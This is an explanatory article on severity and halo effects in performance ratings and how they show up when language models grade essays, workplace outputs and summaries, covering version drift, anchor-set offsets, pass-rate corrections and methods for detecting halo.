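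In performance appraisal, different employees nearly always have different raters. In 2000 the psychologists Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff published an analysis of the ratings 4,492 managers received from their bosses, peers, subordinates and themselves. On both rating instruments, more than half of the variance came from the individual rater rather than the manager's performance. This share includes halo as well as severity. Each manager had a separate set of raters, so the researchers could not tell whether a generous boss was generous to everyone or only to that manager.

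### Twelve model graders and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* used twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen as graders, and all of their scoring cost about $460. The study's hypotheses, exclusion rules and analyses were pre-registered before data collection began. The registration was amended once, before any of the main results existed.

The essays came from two collections. The main one has 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. ENEM graders score five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. The other has 1,400 English essays on four tasks, and two trained human graders scored each essay. Every model scored every essay at least three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable partway through and scored only the Brazilian essays. The models had to return scores without explaining them, so models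 that write out their reasoning first might behave differently.

On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below. The other ten models fell between them, all harsher than the humans. The spread was 219 points, or about 44 per competency, which is more than one step of the scale.

On the same essays, every model's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56. The correlation was .53 for Sonnet 4.6 and .50 for Llama, so anyone choosing by correlation, which doesn't measure how high or low a model's scores are overall, would see little difference between the two.

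The human scores for these essays came from public essay-correction websites, with no record of who gave them, so "189 points too low" means too low by the standard of those websites. The 219-point gap between the models doesn't depend on that standard.

Two trained people also graded the English essays. On each task, their average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the eleven models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will usually span a wider range than two, so standard deviations give a fairer comparison. By that measure, the models' averages still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans' did.

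In the Brazilian data, severity accounted for 16.7% of all the variance in scores, against 56.7% for differences among essays on the same topic. A further 14.3% came from particular graders liking particular essays more or less than their usual severity would predict. Putting these variances into the dependability formula shows what severity costs. With one model scoring all the essays on a topic once, dependability is about .72. With a model picked at random for each essay, it drops to about .59. (Both figures concern how consistently the models tell essays apart, and neither shows that the models are right.)

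A grader's severity also depends on the instructions. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the models' order from harshest to most lenient (Kendall's tau of .89, where 1 is an identical order), but rewording the English rubric changed it much more (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted a model's severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations. So a severity offset measured with one rubric can be badly wrong for another.

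### New versions of the same grader

A model grader's standards can change suddenly when the provider replaces one version with the next, whereas a supervisor's may drift over years. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
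| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups, the average score would fall by 133 points without any change in the pupils' writing. The models ran on a hosted service, so part of a change could come from the service rather than the model.

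Agreement with the human scores clearly changed along with severity in four of the five pairs. This contradicted a pre-registered hypothesis that only severity would change, which would have made the changes hard to notice. The easiest way to catch a change is to have each new version of the grader score an anchor set, a fixed sample of work with trusted scores. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100.

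### Severity beyond essays

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) provides direct evidence about AI outputs. People with experience in the relevant occupation rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. Lyu and Thompson compared the workers' ratings of 4,501 responses with those from 33 grader set-ups, each a combination of a model and a way of using it.

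The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the set-ups accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. Twenty-nine of the 33 set-ups were harsher than the workers on average, and the median set-up rated responses 1.18 points lower. Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest, at 3.23 points below the workers. At the other end, Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly every response the same passing score, which is range restriction as much as leniency.

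As with the essays, agreement about order did not reveal the difference in harshness. Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned model agreed with workers' preferences between responses almost equally often (59.5% and 59.6%, counting a tie as half), but their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

The workers' standard is also open to question. Only one worker rated each response, and a hurried worker may accept a response containing a mistake that a model would catch. Random disagreement among workers can't explain an average gap of three points, but shared leniency could explain some of it. The study does show that the graders disagree greatly with one another, so most of them must be wrong about how much of this work is usable.

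Severity effects are small on some tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate how positive or how toxic AI-written sentences were, using several prompts and scales. The models' average ratings differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. The gap was probably small partly because the tone of a single sentence is much simpler to judge than an essay or a case summary.

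Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second test was pass/fail. The models received 600 AI answers to very difficult questions, along with the correct answers, and graded 96.5% of them correctly on average. In this test, leniency is the share of a grader's errors that are false passes. That share was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one, while accuracy barely changed.

That shift is small in absolute terms, since it concerns roughly 21 errors in 600 verdicts. At that rate, a grader with the minimal prompt makes about 17 false passes and 4 false fails, and overstates the pass rate by about two percentage points. With the long prompt, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On answers where nearly all the graders agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false fail and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass. For most of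 the answers, the test treated the graders' majority verdict as correct, so it would miss any leniency that nearly all of them shared.

Two studies that used the Rasch model found that a grader can be harsh on one criterion and lenient on another. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models fill in a ten-question form about hateful comments, which thousands of people had already completed. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulty at the values from the human ratings to measure the models' severity on the human scale. All nine models were less severe than the median person. On this form a higher score means more hateful, so a "lenient" grader calls comments hateful more readily, which a moderator would call strict.

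The models were especially likely to label a comment as hate speech overall. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they were generally less likely to give high scores than their overall severity predicted. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's severity on that question clearly differed from its overall severity. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the less capable models noticeably more severe, and for GPT-OSS 120B it cut the odds of moving up a step on the scale by nearly half.

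*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared ten older models with two certified human graders on 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. Gemini 2.0 was the harshest model on overall scores, at 1.25 logits above the panel's average severity. On separate criteria, its severity was 0.38 logits for completing the task but 1.06 for language use.

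The two human graders in that study differed widely in severity, at −0.20 and −0.81 logits. The gap of 0.61 logits is about as wide as the range covering eight of the ten models. Trained human graders can agree to within 1% of the scale, as they did on the English essays, but certification doesn't guarantee it. The exact figures from Jiao and colleagues deserve little weight because they are based on only 30 students.

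### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is to subtract a mean offset from each new score the grader gives. The offset is the grader's average score on an anchor set minus the average trusted score for that set. *LLM Judges as Raters* tried this on essays outside the anchor set. The typical error (root mean square) was 191 points out of 1,000 before correction and fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

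Estimating the offset from ten essays thus gave most of the improvement that a hundred could. But 160 points is still a large error. An offset removes only what Cronbach called elevation, the error in the overall level. It doesn't correct a grader's mistakes about which essays are better.

According to the study, a 133-point change equals 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, so one standard deviation is about 180 points. Giving every essay the average human score would therefore produce a typical error of about 180 points. The model graders' errors were slightly larger than that before correction and modestly smaller afterwards.

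With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models in the study, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. Adding an offset estimated from 100 anchor essays cut the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes to 16%. That still left 26% of the essays misclassified, so the corrected scores were not safe to use for deciding who passes.

#### When one offset is not enough

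An offset assumes the grader is equally harsh on good and bad work. On the Brazilian essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Averaged over all the essays and models, they were about 88 points too low. Adding 88 points to every score would correct the average but leave the weakest essays 150 points too high and the strongest 128 too low.

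Part of this pattern comes from luck in the human scores. The essays with the highest human scores include some that were lucky, and a second grader would score those lower without being harsh. The English essays had scores from two humans, so this problem could be avoided by using one human's scores to sort the essays and the other's as the standard. On two of the four tasks, all eleven models still scored weak essays relatively generously and strong ones relatively harshly. The pattern disappeared on the third task and reversed on the fourth, which asked for long narratives. No general rule applies, so each rubric needs its own check.

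A straight-line correction can stretch or compress the scores as well as shift them:

$$y' = \bar{x} + b\,(y - \bar{y})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the trusted scores and the grader's scores on the anchor set. Linear equating, as testing textbooks usually define it, sets $b = \sigma_x/\sigma_y$, which gives the grader's scores the same spread as the trusted ones. To minimize squared error, regression sets $b = r\,\sigma_x/\sigma_y$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

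The difference is considerable when $r$ is only about .5. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports an error of 154 points for linear equating and 178 for equipercentile mapping, which matches scores to the whole distribution of trusted scores. It attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting, but Cronbach's algebra suggests a simpler reason. With a standard deviation of 180 and an average correlation of about .515, matching the full spread should produce an error of about 177, and regression should produce about 154. The study therefore probably used a regression line, and the equipercentile method did badly because it gave the scores more spread than the graders' judgement justified.

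Standardising each grader's scores needs no trusted scores at all. It replaces every score with

$$z = \frac{y - \bar{y}_g}{s_g}$$

where $\bar{y}_g$ and $s_g$ are that grader's own average and standard deviation. This removes differences in both severity and spread, provided that every grader received work of similar quality, for example by random assignment. If one grader happened to get the better answers, standardising erases their advantage. It also leaves no way of knowing whether any answer is good enough, since every grader's average becomes zero.

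The Rasch model works better when many people each score a small and unequal share of the work, as hired workers often do for AI companies. It uses the answers that more than one person scored to estimate each grader's severity, then adjusts its estimate of each answer's quality to account for that severity, so an answer isn't rated lower because it happened to get two harsh graders. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply this approach to the human labels that AI developers use as their standard.

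More flexible corrections have the same limit as the offset. Lyu and Thompson fitted a rising curve that converts each set-up's scores into predicted worker ratings. This removed nearly all of the average bias, yet the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. Pass rates calculated by counting corrected scores of 7 or more were still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points, because predictions of this kind cluster around the average. Predicting the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less, but so did using a constant, without the model grader's scores. A correct overall pass rate therefore doesn't show that the grader contributed anything.

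### Correcting pass rates

A pass/fail grader can make two kinds of error, and a single offset can't represent both. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the grader passes a correct answer and $q_0$ the probability that it fails an incorrect one. If the true share of correct answers is $\theta$, the grader will on average pass a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests:

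$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. One of their examples is a grader that passes 90% of correct answers ($q_1 = .9$) and fails 70% of incorrect ones ($q_0 = .7$). Suppose System A answers 50% of questions correctly and System B answers 90%. The grader will pass 60% of A's answers and 84% of B's. The same grader is therefore too lenient on A and too harsh on B, and it shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

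An offset measured on System A would subtract 10 points from both pass rates and put B at 74%. The formula gives $(.84 - .30)/.60 = .90$, which is B's true pass rate. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the formula stays accurate when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration data and the test data. Several other corrections, including one that works like an offset, become biased in that case.

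To estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, people have to label a sample of answers that the grader has also judged. Uncertainty in these estimates carries over into the corrected result, and dividing by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ increases it. For System A, with labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 59%, even if the grader judged an unlimited number of further answers. If $q_0 + q_1$ is barely more than 1, the grader is close to guessing, and correction can't make its ratings useful.

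Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. GPT-4.1 mini was the grader, and they estimated its error rates from people's votes on a tenth of the pairs. The correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The corrected estimate was no more precise than a win rate calculated from the same human votes alone for any of the seven graders examined on this benchmark. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

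The formula also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every system. If a grader is more lenient with answers from its own model family, or with longer answers, using one pair of rates for all systems will leave that bias in the corrected results.

### When severity can be left alone

If one grader scores every system on the same tasks and is equally harsh to all of them, its harshness doesn't affect the comparison. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better, or which of five draft answers to send to a user, doesn't need to correct for it.

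A grader's harshness or leniency affects the comparison when different graders score different systems, or when a score has to clear a fixed mark. Very harsh grading can also erase differences between answers. If a grader gives both poor and middling answers a 1, the lowest score, adding points afterwards can't separate them again.

A grader may be harsher on some tasks than on others, so its scores are less reliable for comparing tasks than for comparing answers to the same task. Lyu and Thompson found more than 7,000 cases in which a grading set-up ranked the responses within each of two tasks as the workers did, but disagreed with them about which task had the better responses overall. Many of these cases may reflect noise, since each task had only about five responses, with one worker rating each. Still, a company that uses such scores to decide which jobs its AI can already do could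 choose the wrong jobs, even if its grader ranks the answers to each task correctly.

Severity may also matter less when choosing a grader than when using its scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested whether removing each model's severity would change which model agreed best with the human scores. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places in the ranking, but even the largest swap was well within what chance could produce. The test could have detected only large effects, and it covered only the ranking of graders, not of essays.

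For a developer who needs a pass rate, it makes sense to choose the grader that estimates that rate most accurately. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a grader set-up using half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. When they chose the set-up that ordered responses best, its estimate of the share of acceptable responses was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. When they chose the one that estimated this share most accurately, the average error fell to 5.8 points, while accuracy in ordering pairs fell by less than two percentage points.

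## Separating halo from criteria that really go together

Comparing a grader's average with the average of the trusted scores in an anchor set quickly shows whether the grader is harsh. Halo is harder to detect. If a grader's scores for accuracy and clarity correlate at .50, one impression may have influenced both, or accurate answers may tend to be clear.

A small model shows how serious the ambiguity is. Split the grader's error into two parts:

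$$y_{ic} = x_{ic} + h_i + u_{ic}$$

As before, $y_{ic}$ is the score of answer $i$ on criterion $c$ and $x_{ic}$ is the true score. The new terms are $h_i$, the grader's impression of the answer, which shifts all of its scores equally, and $u_{ic}$, random error. Suppose the true scores on each criterion have a variance of 1, and the true scores on two criteria correlate at $\rho$. If the impression has variance $H$, the random error has variance $U$, and neither is related to anything else, the observed correlation is

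$$r = \frac{\rho + H}{1 + H + U}$$

An observed correlation of .50 between accuracy and clarity can come entirely from true halo or entirely from illusory halo. Suppose a grader with no illusory halo but a good deal of random error ($H=0$, $U=.6$) scores answers whose accuracy and clarity truly correlate at .80. The observed correlation is .80/1.60, or .50. If accuracy and clarity are unrelated, a grader with no random error whose impression varies as much as the true scores do ($H=1$, $U=0$) also produces an observed correlation of 1/2.

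Comparing graders with each other is easier. Tallarigo (1988) points out in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes* that true halo is constant when all graders see the same performances. If five model graders score the same answers and one shows much higher correlations between criteria than the rest, that grader has either more illusory halo or less random error. The comparison still doesn't show how much illusory halo any of the five has.

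### Where illusory halo comes from

The psychologist William Cooper, whose 1981 work Tallarigo summarises, defined halo error as the observed correlation between criteria minus the true correlation. He proposed that one source of this error is the rater's belief about which qualities go together. A supervisor who assumes that punctual people are also thorough may remember a punctual worker as thorough, especially months later.

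Cooper tested this idea with Borman's videotapes. He asked people how similar the criteria were and compared their answers with the correlations between criteria in the ratings. The two patterns correlated at .55. But the pattern in the ratings correlated at .89 with the pattern in the true scores, so the graders had mostly picked up relationships that existed in the performances. This may be because they rated each tape right after watching it and had little need to reconstruct anything from memory. It is also possible that the experts who produced the true scores shared the graders' beliefs about how similar the criteria were, in which case the .89 overstates the graders' accuracy.

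A belief of this kind is only one candidate. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, set out three accounts that the psychologists Sebastiano Fisicaro and Charles Lance distinguished in 1990:

- **General impression.** The grader forms an overall opinion of the work, and it affects every score.
- **Salient quality.** One conspicuous feature, such as legible handwriting or a strong voice, dominates the grader's perception and affects the other scores.
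- **Failure to discriminate.** The grader doesn't properly distinguish what the criteria mean, perhaps because of fatigue or unfamiliar guidelines.

These accounts lead to different remedies. Clearer definitions should help a grader who confuses "complete" with "correct", but they won't do much for a grader who raises every score because they like the answer. If fluent prose is the quality that influences the other scores, a developer could have the grader judge accuracy from a bare list of the answer's claims.

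*Tests of Three Causal Models of Halo Rater Error* (Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro, 1994) compared how well the three accounts explained halo in ratings and found the general impression the most defensible. *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal Models of Halo Rater Error* (Lance, LaPointe and Stewart, 1994) examined whether rating conditions could favour one account over another. *Examination of the Relationship Between True Halo and Halo Error in Performance Ratings* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) still described the general impression as the prevailing model. All of this evidence concerns people, and a model grader's scores could follow the same pattern for different reasons.

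### The case against treating halo as an error

In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) described the view of halo that had dominated most of the twentieth century. It held that halo is common, that it is the grader's error, that it arises when a general evaluation inflates the correlations between ratings, and that it does harm. They concluded that every major element of this view was wrong or problematic, and called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research.

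One reason is that graders' scores on different criteria sometimes correlate less than the true scores do. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, discuss several studies with this odd result. The formula above shows how random error can produce it. The inconsistent grader's scores had a correlation of .50, where the true correlation was .80. Adding some real halo ($H=.2$) raises the grader's correlation only to 1.00/1.80, or .56. Subtracting the true correlation then gives a halo error of −.24, even though an impression has raised the correlation.

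Higher correlations can also accompany better ratings. Tallarigo describes a 1986 experiment in which ratings made a day after the performance correlated more strongly across criteria than immediate ratings did. The delayed ratings were also more accurate on two of Cronbach's four components, stereotype and differential accuracy. In Tallarigo's own experiment, higher observed halo went with better accuracy on those same two components but with worse judgement of who was better overall. A larger gap between observed and true correlations, in either direction, went with worse accuracy on the same two components.

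Halo may not be a lasting trait of the grader either. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, tested whether people who showed more halo error on one occasion also showed more on another. Stability averaged .20 when the behaviour changed, and .18 when the people rated changed too. This is hard to reconcile with Borman's finding that halo carried over reasonably well between recruiters and managers. However, he measured observed halo, which can partly reflect a stable habit of spreading scores widely or narrowly.

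Halo also does little harm when only the total matters. *Appraisal Ratings, Halo, and Selection* tested a questionnaire for shop staff that had three separate scales. None of the scales correlated with supervisors' later ratings, but a combined scale did, so ratings high in halo could still help an employer judge whether a selection test worked.

However, in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) showed people sets of tapes that differed widely in true halo, and only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations in the viewers' ratings. If correlations between scores hardly change with the work being rated, they are weak evidence about that work. The critics were right that a high correlation doesn't prove the grader wrong, but it also doesn't prove that the qualities go together.

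### Why subtracting the overall rating fails

In 1980, the psychologist Frank Landy and three colleagues proposed correcting for halo by collecting an overall rating as well, treating it as the rater's general impression, and statistically removing it from every criterion score. But an honest overall rating also reflects the work's real merits, so the correction can remove real differences in quality along with the halo.

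Suppose a grader has no illusory halo, scores five equally variable criteria, and gives an overall rating that is simply their average. Every pair of criteria correlates at $r$, all of it true halo. Removing the overall rating leaves $y_{ic}-\bar{y}_i$, the amount by which each score differs from the answer's average. For $k$ criteria, the correlation between two of these remainders is

$$\frac{(r-1)/k}{(k-1)(1-r)/k} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

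The original correlation cancels out, so with five criteria the result is −.25 whether $r$ was .20 or .90, and whether it came from the answers or from the grader. The correction would make a grader with strong halo look the same as one without it, and it would make criteria that really go together look as if they conflict.

A real overall rating won't exactly equal the average, so the effect is usually less extreme. But Murphy (1982), in *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo*, made the same objection in general terms, arguing that the method inevitably removes some of the true variation in performance. Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982), in *Statistical Control of Halo*, replied to Murphy and two other critics. Henik and Tzelgov (1985), in *Control of Halo Error*, shared the worry and suggested a regression that treats halo as a "suppressor", a variable that improves a prediction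 by accounting for the irrelevant part of another variable. This can help an analyst who has an outside result to predict, such as later sales, but it can't recover the true scores without one.

### Comparing the grader with someone else

More promising methods use information from outside the grader's scores. The most direct is to have experts score the same work and compare the correlations between criteria. If accuracy and clarity correlate at .40 in the experts' scores and .75 in the grader's, the grader has probably added some halo.

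Comparing a single grader with experts can miss real halo. Researchers usually average several experts' scores, which removes much of the random error, but the grader's scores still contain all of it, and random error lowers the grader's correlation between criteria. Experts may also share the impression that misleads the grader, as Eckes and Jin note, and in many settings nobody has expert scores.

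Another approach takes the accuracy score from one grader and the clarity score from another, so one grader's private impression can't link the two. In the model above, the covariance of one grader's two scores is $\rho + H$, and across two graders it is $\rho + C$, where $C$ is the covariance of their impressions. The difference, $H - C$, is the halo that the graders don't share. Eckes and Jin cite evidence that human scores collected this way may contain less illusory halo, but they warn that the same feature of the work can influence several graders in the same way. Two language models trained on similar text could easily both prefer long, confident answers. $C$ would then be large, and the method would count the shared halo as a real relationship between accuracy and clarity.

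### Residual halo and a comparison that reversed

Residual halo is the correlation between criteria that remains after a many-facet Rasch model has predicted each score. To measure it, the analyst subtracts each predicted score from the actual score and correlates the differences across criteria. If a grader scored one essay higher than predicted on every criterion, the differences for that essay would all be positive, which would tend to raise the correlations.

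*LLM Judges as Raters* used this measure to test whether model graders show more halo than trained people. Residual halo averaged .264 for the twelve models on the Brazilian essays and .148 for the trained human graders on two English essay tasks. The difference of .116 was just above the .10 margin the study had set in advance.

But the human average combined results of .00 to .07 on one task with .26 on the other. The models and the humans had also scored different essays, in different languages, with different rubrics. So the study had eleven models score the same English essays on the same criteria as the humans, and analysed all the scores together.

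| | Models: range | Models: median | Two human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter scale (set 7) | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Long narratives (set 8) | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

The comparison reversed. No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either task.

There is reason to distrust this result too. Adding the models' scores to the analysis raised the humans' residual halo from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59, even though the humans' own scores had not changed.

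A likely explanation is how the analysis estimates quality. With two graders, half of the evidence about an essay's quality comes from the grader being examined, so much of that grader's private impression is counted as quality and disappears from the residuals. With thirteen graders, very little of it does. Suppose every grader in both panels scores four criteria with $H=1$ and $U=2$, and their impressions are independent. Using averages instead of a full Rasch model, the expected residual correlation is .11 for the panel of two and .31 for the panel of thirteen.

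The panel's composition could also matter, because eleven of the thirteen graders were models. If models tend to share impressions, the estimated quality will reflect those impressions, and a human who disagrees with them about an essay will appear to have halo. The second comparison may therefore make the models look better than they are.

*LLM Judges as Raters* treats the question as unresolved and calls for a new registered test on the same material. It also reports that a reviewer prompted the extra check after the first result was known, and that a clear failure to find excess halo might not have been examined as closely. Both comparisons used student essays, not AI outputs.

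### Sorting graders with a mixture model

Eckes and Jin quote Murphy, Jako and Anhalt's view that it is "impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings". But they argue that this no longer holds in general, because a model that Kuan-Yu Jin and Ming Ming Chiu published in 2022 can estimate illusory halo from an ordinary set of scores.

The model assumes two classes of grader. For a normal grader, the log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores are

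$$\theta_i - \delta_c - \tau_{ck} - \alpha_g$$

This is the Rasch equation from the previous section, with separate thresholds for each criterion. For a halo grader, they are

$$\theta_i - \tau^*_k - \alpha_g$$

The model for a halo grader omits the criterion's difficulty $\delta_c$ and uses one set of thresholds $\tau^*_k$ for every criterion, so the grader rates as if there were only one criterion. Software estimates the probability that each grader belongs to the halo class. In simulations, Jin and Chiu's model classified more than 99% of graders correctly.

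The model uses differences in difficulty between criteria to identify halo. Suppose candidates generally do well on structure and badly on describing a chart. A grader who gives nearly everyone the same score for both probably belongs to the halo class. If the two criteria are equally difficult, a normal grader would often give equal scores too, so the model can't distinguish the two kinds of grader.

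Eckes and Jin applied the model to the German writing test from the previous section and to a second data set with 12 graders, 206 candidates and nine criteria. In the first set they found one possible halo grader, with a probability of .74, but the estimate was too uncertain to rely on. In the second they found three, with probabilities of .95 or higher. Allowing for halo didn't improve the model's fit to either set, and it changed candidates' ranks by only about one place on average. Each grader had scored few essays and most criteria were similar in difficulty, so the model could have missed some halo.

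Model graders can grade thousands of answers, so they could remove the shortage of scores, but they wouldn't fix a deeper limitation. The statistical model still assumes that a normal grader has only one quality estimate, $\theta_i$, for each answer. Someone who forms a single impression of each answer and then takes one point off every description score would fit the normal equation well. The model detects graders who ignore differences in difficulty between criteria, but a grader can account for those differences and still miss that a particular answer is accurate but unclear.

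### Five criteria, one ranking

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) reported figures on halo in the grading of AI outputs, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. In a single response, a model grader compared each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Each verdict was one of five options, from much better to much worse.

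The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded .93 when averaged over four graders. Feuer and colleagues concluded that the graders could not meaningfully tell the criteria apart.

That conclusion depends on what they correlated, which they do not state. If they used single verdicts, .93 would suggest very strong halo. If they used each AI model's average over the 500 requests, .93 would be much less surprising, because the models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and OPT-125M is probably worse than GPT-4 at nearly everything.

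Averaging scores can make two criteria correlate highly even when the grader shows no halo. Suppose AI models differ in general ability, with a variance of 1, and ability raises correctness and style equally. Within each model's answers, the two qualities vary independently, each with a variance of 1. They then correlate at .50 across single answers from all the models, at .998 across model averages of 500 answers each, and at 0 among one model's answers. The correlation among one model's answers is the most useful for detecting halo, because differences in ability among models don't affect it.

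The other main finding concerns the overall verdicts. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each one, $o_i$, from the five criterion scores $f_{ic}$:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_c \beta_c f_{ic} + \epsilon_i$$

They also tried a curved version with squares and products of the scores. The table gives the share of variation in overall verdicts that the better equation left unexplained. The last column shows how often, on average across the criteria, the software failed to extract a verdict and recorded "no preference" instead. It gives a range where there were several test settings.

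| Grader | Unexplained | Failed extractions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% | 0.6–2.7% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% | 7.9–40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–21.3% |

Failed extractions probably account for some of DeepSeek's poor result, but QwQ had few of them and more than half of its variation was still unexplained.

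Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained share as a failure to follow the rubric, but some of it may come from graders following the prompt, which told them to decide how much each criterion should count for the particular task. The equation uses the same weights for every task. If a grader rightly judged half the tasks on correctness alone and half on style alone, and the two were uncorrelated, the equation would leave 50% unexplained.

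If the two correlated at .93, though, the choice of weights would hardly matter, and the same grader would leave only 3.5% unexplained. Large unexplained shares are therefore hard to reconcile with near-identical criterion scores on each answer, unless the overall verdicts contain a lot of noise or reflect something outside the rubric. The simplest reading is that the .93 describes averages over AI models, while the unexplained shares describe single verdicts. In that case the study gives good evidence that overall verdicts are inconsistent, but much weaker evidence of halo.

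Graders also read in the prompt that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A grader following these instructions would produce some correlation between the two scores even if correct answers were no shorter than incorrect ones.

After the benchmark converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which rank models by wins and losses, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in ratings with the straight equation and 100% with the curved one. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty in the verdicts. Their argument is reasonable, but the perfect fit is poor evidence for it. The curved equation has 21 coefficients and no set contained more than 12 AI models, so if they fitted it to one set, it would match the ratings perfectly whatever the scores were.

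Feuer and colleagues also had graders judge three of the criteria in isolation. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of AI models stayed largely the same. They conclude that scoring everything in one response did not cause the problems they found. True halo would also produce a stable ranking, since a strong model should do well on correctness and style whether or not a grader considers them together.

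### Experts, crowd workers and models on the same summaries

A later study, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), includes the expert comparison that Feuer and colleagues lacked. It used 1,600 news summaries written by older AI systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Two model graders, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored the same summaries, with a separate prompt for each criterion.

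The study used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely scores on different criteria matched, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. In the experts' scores, coherence grouped with relevance (.52) and consistency with fluency (.43), while alpha was slightly negative for every pair across the two groups. In the crowd workers' scores, alpha was between .36 and .57 for every pair. Averaged over all six pairs, alpha was .05 for the experts, .45 for the crowd, .10 for Gemma and .06 for Qwen.

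By this measure, the models separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, but grouped them differently. Gemma's closest pair was coherence and fluency (.53, compared with −.17 for the experts). Its least similar pair was consistency and fluency (−.42), which the experts had grouped together. In Qwen's ratings, consistency was separate from the other three criteria, which were weakly related to each other.

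Alpha is an awkward measure of halo because it also falls when one criterion has higher scores than another. Suppose a grader gives three summaries 3, 4 and 5 for consistency and 1, 2 and 3 for fluency. The correlation between the two criteria is 1, and the grader may have judged only overall quality. But the version of alpha that treats scores as ordinary numbers is 0. A grader with complete halo could therefore appear to distinguish between the criteria just by scoring one more harshly.

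The experts gave about 90% of summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency and for fluency, but only 49% for coherence, so the two groups of criteria in their ratings probably partly reflect how high the scores were. Both models gave high scores for consistency but much lower scores than the experts for fluency. The models' fluency rubric penalised formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case. Their low fluency scores may therefore explain some of their apparent ability to separate criteria.

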